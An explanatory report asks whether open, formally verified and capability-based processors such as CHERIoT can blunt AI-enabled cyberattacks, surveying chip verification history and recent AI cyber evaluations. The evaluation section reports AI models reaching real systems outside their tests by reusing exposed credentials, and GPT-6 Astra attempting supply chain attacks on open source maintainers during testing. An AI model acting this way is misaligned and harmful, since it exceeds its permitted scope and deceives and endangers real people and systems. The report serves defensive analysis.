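# Can verifiable open hardware blunt AI-enabled cyberattacks?

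## What do "open" and "verified" mean for a chip?

Verifiable open hardware is computer hardware whose design anyone may read and whose correctness outsiders can check, including, as far as possible, in the finished chip. The idea first appealed to engineers who did not trust chip makers or the governments that might pressure them. It now also appeals to some security engineers because AI systems can find and exploit software flaws quickly and cheaply. These engineers argue that computers need a better foundation than software that vendors patch after each attack. They want to build on chips whose designers publish the source, prove it correct mathematically, and add circuits that stop software bugs from leading to break-ins.

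People in this debate often take "open" to mean "checked" and "verified" to mean "safe". Tracing a chip from idea to finished product clears up most of the confusion, because each word usually applies to only one stage of the process.

### From specification to silicon

A processor's design begins with an instruction set architecture, or ISA, which specifies what each instruction does, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. Programmers and chip designers both work from it, so one program can run on chips from several makers. RISC-V is an ISA that anyone may implement. Whoever writes or extends an ISA can introduce a flaw, either a wrong rule or a gap. For example, the security researcher Fabian Thomas explained to Michely (2024), in *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU*, that RISC-V lets manufacturers invent their own extra instructions but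 has no central registry of them, so two makers can give the same instruction code different meanings. Any reader of a published specification might notice such a problem, but people attempting a proof are the most likely to, because they have to define exactly what every instruction should do.

Designers then write the register-transfer level source, or RTL. It looks like a computer program, and it describes what the chip stores and how the stored values change at each tick of the clock. Most accidental design mistakes enter here. A deliberate flaw could also enter here, through an employee or a block of circuitry from an outside supplier. If the company publishes its RTL, outsiders can look for both kinds of flaw; otherwise only its own staff and contractors can. A chip can use an open ISA and still have unpublished RTL. *RISCover* (Thomas, García Arribas et al., 2025) tested eight RISC-V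 processors on general sale and found published source for only two.

Next, in a step called synthesis, software translates the RTL into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the wires between them. A faulty or sabotaged tool can produce gates that do something the RTL does not, and reading the RTL will not reveal it. The company can run a separate program to check that the netlist matches the RTL, but outsiders seldom can, since few companies release netlists.

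More tools arrange the gates and wires into a layout, the geometric pattern for each layer of the chip. A specialist shop uses the layout to make masks, the stencils through which the factory prints the pattern onto silicon. Designers often add memory blocks, voltage regulators and connection pads at this point, under licences that forbid publishing them. Layout contractors, mask makers and the factory could all alter the chip. In his blog essay *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang recalls editing masks himself and remarks how malleable a chip remains after the design has gone to the factory. Only someone who has the layout files and can compare them with the masks would catch an unwanted edit.

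Then the factory prints, cuts, tests and packages the chip. Its electrical tests are good at catching accidental defects but much worse at catching a hardware trojan, a malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture. After that, couriers, customs officers or warehouse staff could swap or alter a device before it reaches the buyer.

Buyers have very little means of checking a chip. Experts can review a software program and publish its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file does. A computer can then confirm in moments that its copy is the one they reviewed. Huang argues that hardware has no such fingerprint. To compare a modern chip with its layout in full detail, a laboratory normally has to strip it layer by layer under an electron microscope, so the inspected chip can't be put to use afterward. Less destructive imaging exists, but according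 to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), physical inspection commonly needs a trusted reference image or the layout files, without which interpretation becomes subjective.

Huang concludes that "open hardware is precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware", meaning that neither gives a user an inherent reason for trust. That is right about tampering on the way to the user, but too strong for remote attacks, which mostly exploit mistakes that the designers or programmers made. Published source gives other people a chance to find the designers' mistakes before attackers do.

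### Testing and proof

Testing means running a design on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. It finds many bugs but can't show that none remain, because there are too many possible inputs to try. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> of them, so a machine trying a billion every second would need more than 580 years. A processor is far more complex, and its behaviour also depends on what it did before. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof, checked by software, that the design meets a written specification in every case the proof covers. A bounded proof covers only a limited number of steps, while an unbounded proof holds however long the chip runs.

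Proving a chip's published design correct doesn't remove the need to test the chip itself, because the two may differ. Thomas and his colleagues found a flaw they named GhostWrite in the C910 processor from T-Head, a subsidiary of Alibaba. It lets an ordinary program write to memory it has no right to access. The team ran the same instructions on chips from several makers, looked for the one that behaved differently, and found the flaw within a second. A proof about the published C910 source could not have found it, because that source omits the whole part of the sold processor that contains the flaw.

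The opposite case is Ibex, a small RISC-V processor core with a public design that its maintainers had tested extensively. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) report an error that this testing had missed in how the core checked permission to fetch instructions. They did not think it was a significant vulnerability.

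The limits of what a proof covers have caused trouble before. In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory, designed a microprocessor named VIPER for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear plant control. Promotional literature credited it with "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification. Avra Cohn, who did much of the proving at Cambridge, was uncomfortable with this language. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn pointed out that a proof relates one description to another. The physical chip and the intention in the architect's head are not descriptions, so a proof cannot cover either of them. Any claim that a device is verified should therefore state the level of description at which it was verified. VIPER's designers had described it at several levels of detail, and Cohn had fully connected only the top two. That proof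 did not depend on the chip's arithmetic, because both descriptions used the same symbol for the arithmetic unit. Cohn also found errors in the descriptions that the manufactured chips apparently did not share, probably because the manufacturers and the provers had worked from different texts.

An outside review commissioned by NASA, Brock and Hunt's *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991), found insufficient evidence that anyone had proved the gate-level design against the top-level specification. Brock and Hunt also thought the specification had too little detail. It defined addition as an operation on strings of bits and never tied it to signed numbers, so a programmer could not use it to prove that a program added two signed numbers correctly. By May 1991 the matter had reached Parliament and the courts. A defence minister referred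 to a "debate among theoreticians", said that nobody had found an error in the design, and added that his ministry was not using VIPER in any safety-critical system (Hansard, 1991). He may well have been right about the design, but the advertised claim went further than the evidence. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, observed in *Nature* that the dispute depended on what people understood "proof" to mean.

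Cohn's rule is still the best guide to modern claims. Some proofs cover only the specification. For example, a team from Cambridge, Edinburgh, Arm and SRI International proved security properties of the architecture of Morello, an experimental Arm processor, in work listed on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper. Such a proof shows that the architecture's rules would protect a program if a chip obeyed them. Showing that a given chip's RTL obeys them takes a separate proof, and no proof can show that the silicon matches the RTL.

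### Four properties that come apart

The Open Source Hardware Association's *Definition* requires that anyone may study, modify, make and sell an open design, so publishing it is not enough. The most prominent example is OpenTitan, an open root of trust, which is a small security chip that checks a device's firmware before the device starts. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced that Chromebooks containing the chip were on sale. Google's evidence for the quality of the design is mainly testing, with more than 40,000 tests run every night and coverage above 90%, though there is also a proof for one component, the Ibex core.

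Publishing a chip's source code guarantees little by itself. T-Head also published the source of its C906 processor, and that source contained a flaw that lets any program freeze the machine. Anyone could have seen the flaw in the public code, but Thomas and colleagues found it by testing finished chips and then reproduced it from the source.

Ploix and colleagues proved that the RTL of one open design, CHERIoT-Ibex, makes exactly the memory requests that the ISA specification calls for. CHERIoT-Ibex is a version of Ibex to which Microsoft added CHERI, an extension that replaces ordinary pointers (the memory addresses that programs pass around) with unforgeable ones that carry their own access limits. While working on the proof, they found around 30 bugs. Four of these broke the rule that a program can never widen its own access, on which CHERI's protection depends. So for a time CHERIoT-Ibex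 was public and designed for security but still had flaws in its basic protection. The proof omits multiplication and division, debug mode, and an optional set of instructions in which another group found a bug. The method also doesn't require openness, since a company could run the same proof on a design it keeps secret.

A proof does not make a processor protective either. A protective processor blocks or contains attacks on the software it runs, above all attacks through memory-safety bugs, which let a program read or write memory it should not. Suppose a program reserves space for a 16-character name and then copies in 40 characters. The extra characters overwrite whatever is stored next to that space, and an attacker who controls them may be able to take over the program. Ploix and colleagues verified plain Ibex and CHERIoT-Ibex by the same method. Plain Ibex can block access to whole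 regions of memory, but within a region that the program may use, it will carry out the bad copy, as its specification requires. CHERIoT-Ibex should block the copy, provided the software set the right limits on the pointer to that space.

Closed designs can also protect memory. Arm's small processors offer a memory protection unit, which Huang calls a "proprietary hack" in bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x*, though he grants that it provides some memory security.

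The last property is that someone can inspect the finished chip. Baochip-1x, the subject of that essay, is a security chip that Huang had built with this in mind. Huang (2023) had shown that short-wave infrared light passes through silicon, so a lightly modified digital camera can photograph a chip's circuitry from behind without harming it. According to bunnie studios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, the method can rule out hidden extra logic with more than a couple of dozen flip-flops, the cells that each store one bit, on a chip of Baochip's generation. It can also confirm that the number of memory blocks matches the published source, but it cannot make out individual wires. The method does not need a fully open chip, and Baochip's internal bus framework, USB circuitry and analogue parts remain closed.

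Inspection also does not show whether the design is good. After Huang published the essay, a reader who had gone through the source objected that the chip's encryption block used an outdated defence against side channels, which leak secrets through timing, power use or other physical or shared effects rather than through the program's output. Huang had not designed that block and replied that the criticism could well be correct. An infrared photograph would have shown that the block was present and correctly built. The reader could raise the question because the source was published.

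Correctness proofs can miss side channels for a related reason. The CHERIoT-Ibex proof establishes which requests the processor sends to memory but not exactly when it sends them, and that timing can leak a secret. Spectre and Meltdown, the best-known processor vulnerabilities of the past decade, also use side channels, and Thomas and colleagues note that the affected processors were following their specification.

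### What would count as blunting an attack

These properties do little against AI-enabled attackers unless they change what those attackers can do. In the rest of this report, hardware meaningfully blunts such attacks if, on machines in real use, it either removes a large share of the attack paths that intruders can actually use or durably raises the resources an attack requires.

Attackers choose their route, so closing one achieves little if few of them use it or if others are just as easy. Memory-safety flaws are the obvious candidate for a large share of attacks. Ploix and colleagues cite a 2019 Microsoft report that attributed 70% of all security vulnerabilities to them. But the figure is a share of vulnerabilities, not attacks, and an attacker needs only one vulnerability that works.

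"Durably" is there because AI weakens some obstacles to attackers much faster than others. An obstacle that consists of weeks of tedious expert work, such as puzzling out an undocumented chip, shrinks as machines take over that work. A processor that blocks an illegal memory access will still block it on the millionth attempt, assuming the circuit is correct. The security engineer Dino Dai Zovi, quoted in Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, argues more broadly that if AI makes finding and exploiting flaws 10 to 100 times easier, any code that a system exposes unnecessarily becomes a liability 10 to 100 times greater. He recommends exposing less and trusting fewer components. Hardware can help with that, though much of the trimming is software work that needs no new chip.

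An impressive prototype makes it easy to forget the condition about real machines. Huang expected to have a few thousand production Baochips to sell in the first batch. Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x* campaign raised $37,038. By comparison, T-Head reports selling more than four billion processors, and its C906 and C910 both turned out to have serious flaws.

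## What can AI systems now do in a cyberattack?

A break-in usually takes three kinds of work: finding a flaw in a system, turning it into an exploit (a working method of using the flaw to take control or steal data), and carrying out the intrusion, which means getting into a network, moving between machines and reaching the target. Protective hardware acts mainly on the exploit. The bug stays in the software, but an attacker who triggers it should get a crash instead of control. The hardware doesn't help against an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, because that takes no exploit. It is therefore more useful here to know how far AI has automated each kind of work than to grade its hacking ability overall.

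### Finding flaws

Software makers are fixing far more flaws than they used to. In October 2026, developers patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a great many servers. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave that figure when he launched the agency's annual report, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Horne added that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and he credited AI with helping to find and fix vulnerabilities faster.

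These figures count repairs and don't separate the bugs AI found from those people found. Some of the bugs may have been useless to an attacker. The figures are also partly good news, since an attacker can't use a flaw on a machine whose owner has installed the fix.

AI also finds flaws that don't come from faulty code. Over two weeks, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, used a range of leading models to search a test copy of the institute's own research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, including an error in the cloud settings that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Human specialists still picked the target, directed the search and made the repairs. No processor could have caught the settings error, because the computer was working as designed when it followed the wrong setting.

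### Turning a flaw into an exploit

An attacker who knows about a bug in a program still has to work out how to exploit it. Writing a reliable exploit for a modern browser or operating system used to take scarce experts a lot of time, and that scarcity protected many systems whose code had numerous vulnerabilities.

Before April 2025, no AI model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, a standard form of hacking test in which the player has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of its attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit writing, though this mostly means that the test has become too easy to measure further progress. It also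 found exploitable zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, in browser and operating system targets without human help, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

AI models still fail many challenges on harder tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from FrontierCyber, which sets models concrete security objectives on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved between 14% and 17% at each of those levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that human ideas of difficulty are an unreliable guide to how difficult a challenge will be for a model.

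If a model with a 39% success rate fails mostly by chance, an attacker can rerun it and will probably succeed within a few tries, since each try costs only money. If it instead always solves some targets and never solves others, more tries won't help. A good protective processor is meant to put as many targets as possible in the group the model never solves. We can't tell from success rates averaged over many challenges how large that group is today.

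In November 2026, OpenAI rated both of its GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, "Critical" for cybersecurity. As OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework, a model gets this rating if it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal.

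### Carrying out a whole intrusion

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must plan an attack, link many steps together and recover when one fails. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

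At that point a human tester was arguably still cheaper. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, estimated that each full success by the model cost roughly $2,900 to $3,500, including failed attempts, compared with $1,750 to $2,625 for an experienced tester. Bowley assumed that the human would need 14 hours. With AISI's figure of 20 hours, the same hourly rates give $2,500 to $3,800, about the same as the model's cost.

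That comparison soon went out of date. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that when AISI retested a newer version of Mythos Preview, it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks these skills increasingly come as a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working independently. If that's right, developers can't easily build a model that programs well without also making it capable of cyberattacks.

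AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a range that it expected to last. The range simulates the office network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, the range has no deliberate route for models to discover, so a model had to find a way through that the builders had not intended.

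GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At Bowley's hourly rates, $168 buys about an hour of a human tester's time. It is also about a twentieth of Bowley's rough estimate of what a success on the easier range cost in April.

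Headlines reported the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared that time with AISI's five months of work, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI spent those months building the test. Without a time for human attackers on the same network, nobody can say exactly how far ahead of them the model is.

AISI was struck more by how the two Astra models succeeded than by how fast they did. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, whereas earlier models had applied known techniques. AISI called this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its ranges before, according to CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

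The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking, according to the abstract of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security staff watched for the intruder or responded, so the runs can't show whether a model would have escaped notice on a live network. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. The models had no login details, but Thesis9 reports that AISI regards them as having started with a foothold inside.

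The models had no internet access, which made the task harder. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This left fewer ways to break in but also less to search, so its effect on difficulty is unclear. AISI describes the result as a lower bound on what these models can do.

The Last Ones also starts with the attacker already able to reach the network, so neither range measures how well a model breaks in from outside. AISI plans to separate the two starting points in the next version of Zero Energy. Until then, the evidence is strongest on what a model can do once it has access to a network, and weakest on whether it can work undetected while a competent security team is watching.

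The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has tighter safeguards than the one AISI tested, and OpenAI reserves a more permissive version for approved security users. Criminals may therefore depend more on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. In 2025 AISI estimated that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber ability, and it later measured a smaller gap. It cautioned that the later measurement could not be used to predict whether open models would match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Even with a 10-month lag, open-weight models would reach roughly GPT-6.2 Astra's ability during 2027.

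### What attackers are doing with AI

The attacks that security agencies describe are much cruder than those in the tests. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. By late September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, as Martin noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

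On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using agentic offensive frameworks, programs designed for authorised security testing that let an AI model run hacking tools by itself. They paired these with cheap open models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. In Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the NCSC describes these attackers as faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working without such tools. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an October compromise of the European Commission.

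The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the AI agents ran tools that a typical attacker could already get. The activity was noisy and so easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future frameworks might be stealthier. The NCSC judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

People still do part of the work in these attacks. Faisal's *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC described automated attempts against organisations' internet-facing services in quick succession. Some caused downtime, while others left a foothold that an AI agent or a human could use later. At least one attack may have been more fully automated. The consultancy Booz Allen regards the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as the first time a model carried an attack through every stage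 outside a laboratory, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

Other observers differ more in tone than in substance. *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that research released around the Black Hat security conference in August found AI adding speed and scale to familiar methods without replacing them. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI tipping the scales toward cyber adversaries*, reports that Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, thinks attackers already move faster than modern defences can handle. Palo Alto Networks sells defences, so it has a commercial reason to be alarmed. Still, the two views are compatible, because an attack can use familiar methods and be too fast for defenders.

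A week after its calm-sounding November post, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), about the Zero Energy result. The two posts are compatible, because the first was about criminals using cheap models on old weaknesses and the second was about what the strongest models can do when nothing restrains them. The first post may also miss attacks that quietly use new flaws, because victims are less likely to notice and report them.

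### Break-ins that need no exploit

Current attacks cast doubt on the idea that better chips are the answer to AI-enabled hacking. The NCSC's examples of weaknesses that AI can now find in minutes were a forgotten key and an unprotected API, an interface through which programs request data or services. An intruder who finds a key can use it exactly as its owner would, so the processor carries out only permitted operations and has nothing to block.

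Strong models take these routes too, since even a model that can write a browser exploit doesn't need one if it finds a working password. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

Deception also bypasses the chip's protections. An employee who believes a false message may hand over a password or approve a payment even if every program works correctly. Attackers can deceive software developers too. According to Gooding's title, GPT-6 Astra attempted supply chain attacks on the maintainers of open source software during testing. In a supply chain attack, the attacker corrupts a trusted component, which victims then install themselves. A processor that confines each component to the memory it needs can limit the damage,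 but it can't detect that the component's author has been replaced or tricked.

Some known flaws that owners have not patched are memory-safety bugs, and a protective processor could block attacks on those until the patch is installed. That would be valuable when vendors issue hundreds of fixes at a time and AI shortens the interval before someone exploits the flaws. But an organisation that has not installed a free update is unlikely to have bought new computers, so the machines that most need the protection will often be the last to get it.

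It is unclear how many of the current attacks such processors could have stopped. The NCSC's "nearly everything" is a judgement about good practice, and it does not separate memory-safety bugs from stolen credentials and other causes. If organisations follow the agency's advice, the easy routes will close and attackers will have more reason to spend $168, or the price at that time, on finding a new one. Some of the new routes will exploit memory-safety bugs, where a processor can intervene. The case for protective hardware is therefore strongest for organisations that already do the basics well and face attackers with the best models.

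## Which software attacks can a processor stop?

An ordinary processor treats a pointer as a plain number. If a program asks for the byte at address 1,064, the processor fetches it as long as the program may use that region of memory, because the number does not indicate which object the programmer meant. Most memory-safety attacks exploit the lack of that information. CHERI stores it beside the address in an enlarged pointer, called a capability, and the hardware checks it at every access. The University of Cambridge and SRI International, an American research institute, developed CHERI with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA.

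### What a capability contains

In CHERIoT, the version for small embedded chips, a capability has 65 bits. OpenTitan's *CHERIoT Memory Subsystem Technical Specification* lists these as a 32-bit address, 32 bits of information about the address, and a one-bit validity tag. On 64-bit computers, a capability has 128 bits plus the tag.

The validity tag marks a capability as genuine. The processor keeps tags outside the memory that programs can address, so no program can write one directly. If a program overwrites any part of a stored capability with ordinary data, the hardware clears the tag, and the capability can no longer be used to access memory. A standard step in many attacks is to replace a pointer with an address the attacker chooses. With tags, the program can still read that address as a number but cannot use it to access memory.

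A capability's bounds set which memory it covers, and its permissions set what a program may do there, such as reading, writing or running the contents as code. In CHERIoT, no single capability allows both writing and running. A program may still hold two capabilities for the same memory, one for writing and one for running, but it must use the right one for each action, as Microsoft's *What's the smallest variety of CHERI?* (2022) explains.

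Programs can make a new capability only from one they already hold, and the new one never has wider bounds or more permissions than its parent. CTSRD-CHERI's *Architectural rules for capability use* calls this rule "monotonicity". When a CHERIoT chip starts, it has three root capabilities: one for running code, one for reading and writing memory, and one for sealing. The start-up code derives narrower capabilities from these for each part of the system, and once it finishes, nothing runs with full rights until the next reset. Researchers have proved that an earlier CHERI architecture obeys monotonicity, but bugs in a particular chip can still break the rule, as four of those in CHERIoT-Ibex did.

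A program can hold a sealed capability and pass it on, but can't change it or use it to reach memory until code with the matching right unseals it. The processor automatically unseals one kind, the sealed entry, when a program jumps to it. A caller can therefore use a sealed entry to start a function from its beginning, but not to read the function's code or jump into the middle of it.

### One byte too many

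Suppose a program reserves 64 bytes for an incoming message, at addresses 1,000 to 1,063. The memory allocator, the code that hands out memory, returns a capability with a lower bound of 1,000 and an upper bound of 1,064, the first address out of reach. The processor lets the program write the 64th byte of the message to address 1,063. If the program tries to write a 65th byte to 1,064, the processor stops the instruction and reports a bounds violation, leaving the data at 1,064 unchanged.

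The program may calculate the address 1,064, since C programmers often use a pointer just past the end of an object to mark where to stop. The processor checks the bounds only when the program uses the pointer to access memory. *Two Stories for "What is CHERI?"* demonstrates this check with a common mistake, in which a short program copies "abcd" into a four-byte buffer but C adds a fifth byte, a zero, to mark the end of the text. The program will probably seem to work on a normal computer, but on a CHERI system the processor blocks the fifth byte and the program ends.

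The bounds of a 64-byte buffer are exact, but those of larger objects may not be. Two full 32-bit bounds would take 64 bits, but a CHERIoT capability has only 22 bits left for them after the permissions and the sealing field. *CHERIoT Architecture specification* (Amar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides the 22 bits into a 4-bit exponent, E, and two 9-bit numbers, B for the base and T for the top. Both bounds must be multiples of 2<sup>E</sup>. The largest 9-bit number is 511, so an object with exponent E can be at most 511 × 2<sup>E</sup> bytes long.

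A 5,000-byte object is too big for E = 3, which allows 4,088 bytes. It needs E = 4, which allows 8,176 bytes and requires bounds that are multiples of 16. Since 5,000 ÷ 16 = 312.5, the object takes up 313 units of 16 bytes, or 5,008 bytes.

The processor can rebuild the full bounds from so few bits because a pointer usually stays close to its own object. Say the object starts at address 40,000, which is 2,500 units of 16 bytes, and ends at 45,008, which is 2,813 units. The capability stores only the remainders after division by 512, so B = 452 and T = 253. The processor gets the rest from the pointer's current address by working out which block of 8,192 bytes (512 × 16) it falls in. For a pointer to 40,000, the calculation runs as follows:

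- The address is in block 4, since 40,000 ÷ 8,192 is between 4 and 5.
- The base is (4 × 512 + 452) × 16 = 40,000.
- T is smaller than B, so the top must lie in the next block, and it is (5 × 512 + 253) × 16 = 45,008.

If the program moves the pointer to 44,000, the address falls in block 5 and its remainder is 190. Because 190 is smaller than B, the processor looks for the base one block back and arrives at the same two bounds.

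Because of the rounding, a program can write to the eight bytes after its 5,000-byte object without causing a trap. This is harmless only if the allocator leaves those bytes empty and starts the object at an address that is a multiple of 16. CHERIoT's guide for programmers describes an alternative operation that returns an invalid capability if the hardware can't represent the exact size. In either case, the hardware enforces the bounds the software requested. Microsoft counts the allocator among the few components the whole system must trust, because an allocator that sets the wrong bounds removes the protection.

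CHERI's check always gives the same result for the same access. When introducing its work with Arm's Morello processor, Microsoft (2022) stressed that CHERI does not rely on secrets, whereas memory tagging, which Apple's MIE builds on, compares small tags that an attacker might guess or discover. The difference matters when an attacker can use a cheap AI model to make many guesses.

### Memory that the program has given back

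Bounds provide spatial safety, which means a pointer to one object can't reach another. They don't provide temporal safety, which concerns when a program uses memory. A program might keep a customer's record in 64 bytes of memory, free that memory when the customer leaves, and fail to discard one pointer to it. The allocator then reuses those 64 bytes for something else. The leftover capability still has a valid tag and correct bounds, so the processor accepts it. If an attacker controls the new contents, the old code will treat them as a customer record. Programmers call this bug a use after free.

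To stop a program from using memory after freeing it, the system has to invalidate every old capability to that memory before reusing it. CHERIoT keeps one extra bit for every eight bytes of memory. When a program frees an object, the allocator sets the object's bits. Whenever the processor loads a capability from memory, it checks the corresponding bit and invalidates the capability by clearing its tag if the program has freed the object. A sweep through all memory removes the remaining stale capabilities before the allocator reuses the space. The sweep is practical on a microcontroller with a few hundred kilobytes to search.

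A server may have many gigabytes of memory to sweep for old capabilities. CheriBSD, the CHERI version of the FreeBSD operating system, quarantines the memory that ordinary programs free until a sweep has invalidated the old capabilities to it. Until then, a stale pointer still works, but the memory hasn't been reallocated, so an attacker can't fill it with new contents. A newer research design, PICASSO, gives each allocation one of about two million identity numbers. The system can cancel a number in a table, which disables every pointer to the freed object at once.

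Both designs protect only the heap, the memory that programs request and free explicitly. Functions also keep temporary data on the stack, and a pointer to that data can outlive the function. Designers had left out stack protection partly because they considered such bugs rare and hard to exploit. In *FRESCO*, Gülmez, Jordan and colleagues (2026) point out that these bugs still produce medium- and high-severity vulnerability reports, and they argue that AI agents that develop exploits make full coverage more urgent. Their design numbers each run of a function that might leak such a pointer and cancels the number when the function returns. They have run it on an emulator and on a reconfigurable chip, with a slowdown of about 4% on a standard set of programs. The protection is feasible, but no processor on sale includes it yet.

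### Compartments

Bounds and tags also let developers divide a program into compartments, each consisting of some code, its data and the capabilities it holds. Code can reach only the memory its capabilities cover, so a video decoder with no capability for the password store can't read the passwords, even if an attacker controls the decoder completely.

When one CHERIoT compartment calls another, trusted code called the switcher clears the registers that the called compartment shouldn't see, blocks access to the caller's part of the stack and wipes the rest. Microsoft kept the switcher to fewer than 200 instructions so that people could check it by hand. If the called compartment crashes, the switcher can return control to the caller. Even the scheduler, which decides what runs next, can't access the data of the tasks it manages, so an attacker who took it over could stop the device from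 working but couldn't read its secrets.

Compartments are the main way CHERI helps against flaws unrelated to memory and the supply chain attacks described earlier. How much they help depends on how well the software divides up its rights, and dividing them well is still difficult on larger systems. Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues (2026), in *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux*, agree that CHERI stops memory corruption but report weaknesses in how those two operating systems isolate compartments.

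### How many flaws would this stop?

Memory-safety bugs make up a large share of serious flaws in most counts by companies that write a lot of C and C++. Besides Microsoft's 70%, Mhassni's *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs* (2026) lists about 70% of serious security bugs in Google's Chromium browser project and 32 of 34 critical and high-severity bugs in a Mozilla count. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) cites a 2024 Google estimate that comes closer to measuring attacks, attributing 75% of the vulnerabilities exploited in zero-day attacks to memory safety.

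CHERI would not stop all of these. The best-known estimate comes from Joly, ElSherei and Amar (2020), in *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*. They worked for Microsoft's security response centre, and they went through all the memory-safety vulnerabilities that Microsoft had received in 2019, asking whether CHERI would have stopped each one. They concluded that it would have stopped at least two thirds, in combination with other defences. Gülmez, Englund and colleagues (2024), in *Mon CHÉRI*, break the result down:

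- CHERI in its default configuration, without temporal safety, would have stopped 31%.
- Partial temporal safety for the heap would have added 24%.
- Protection against reading memory that the program never filled in would have added at least 12%, for a total of 67%.

The estimate is theoretical and assumes features that a given CHERI system may not have. For example, CHERI itself doesn't prevent programs from reading uninitialised memory, so the last 12% depends on compilers and allocators that clear memory first, or on extra hardware such as the prototype in *Mon CHÉRI*. Gao and Melham, in *End-to-End Formal Verification of a RISC-V Processor Extended with Capability Pointers*, call the 31% conservative because advanced features can raise it to 67%. That is fair for a system with those features, but 31% is the relevant figure for a system without them.

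Joly and colleagues counted only memory-safety vulnerabilities, so the 31% is not a share of all vulnerabilities. If memory-safety bugs made up 70% of Microsoft's vulnerabilities in that year too, CHERI would have stopped roughly 22% of the total by default and 47% with everything switched on.

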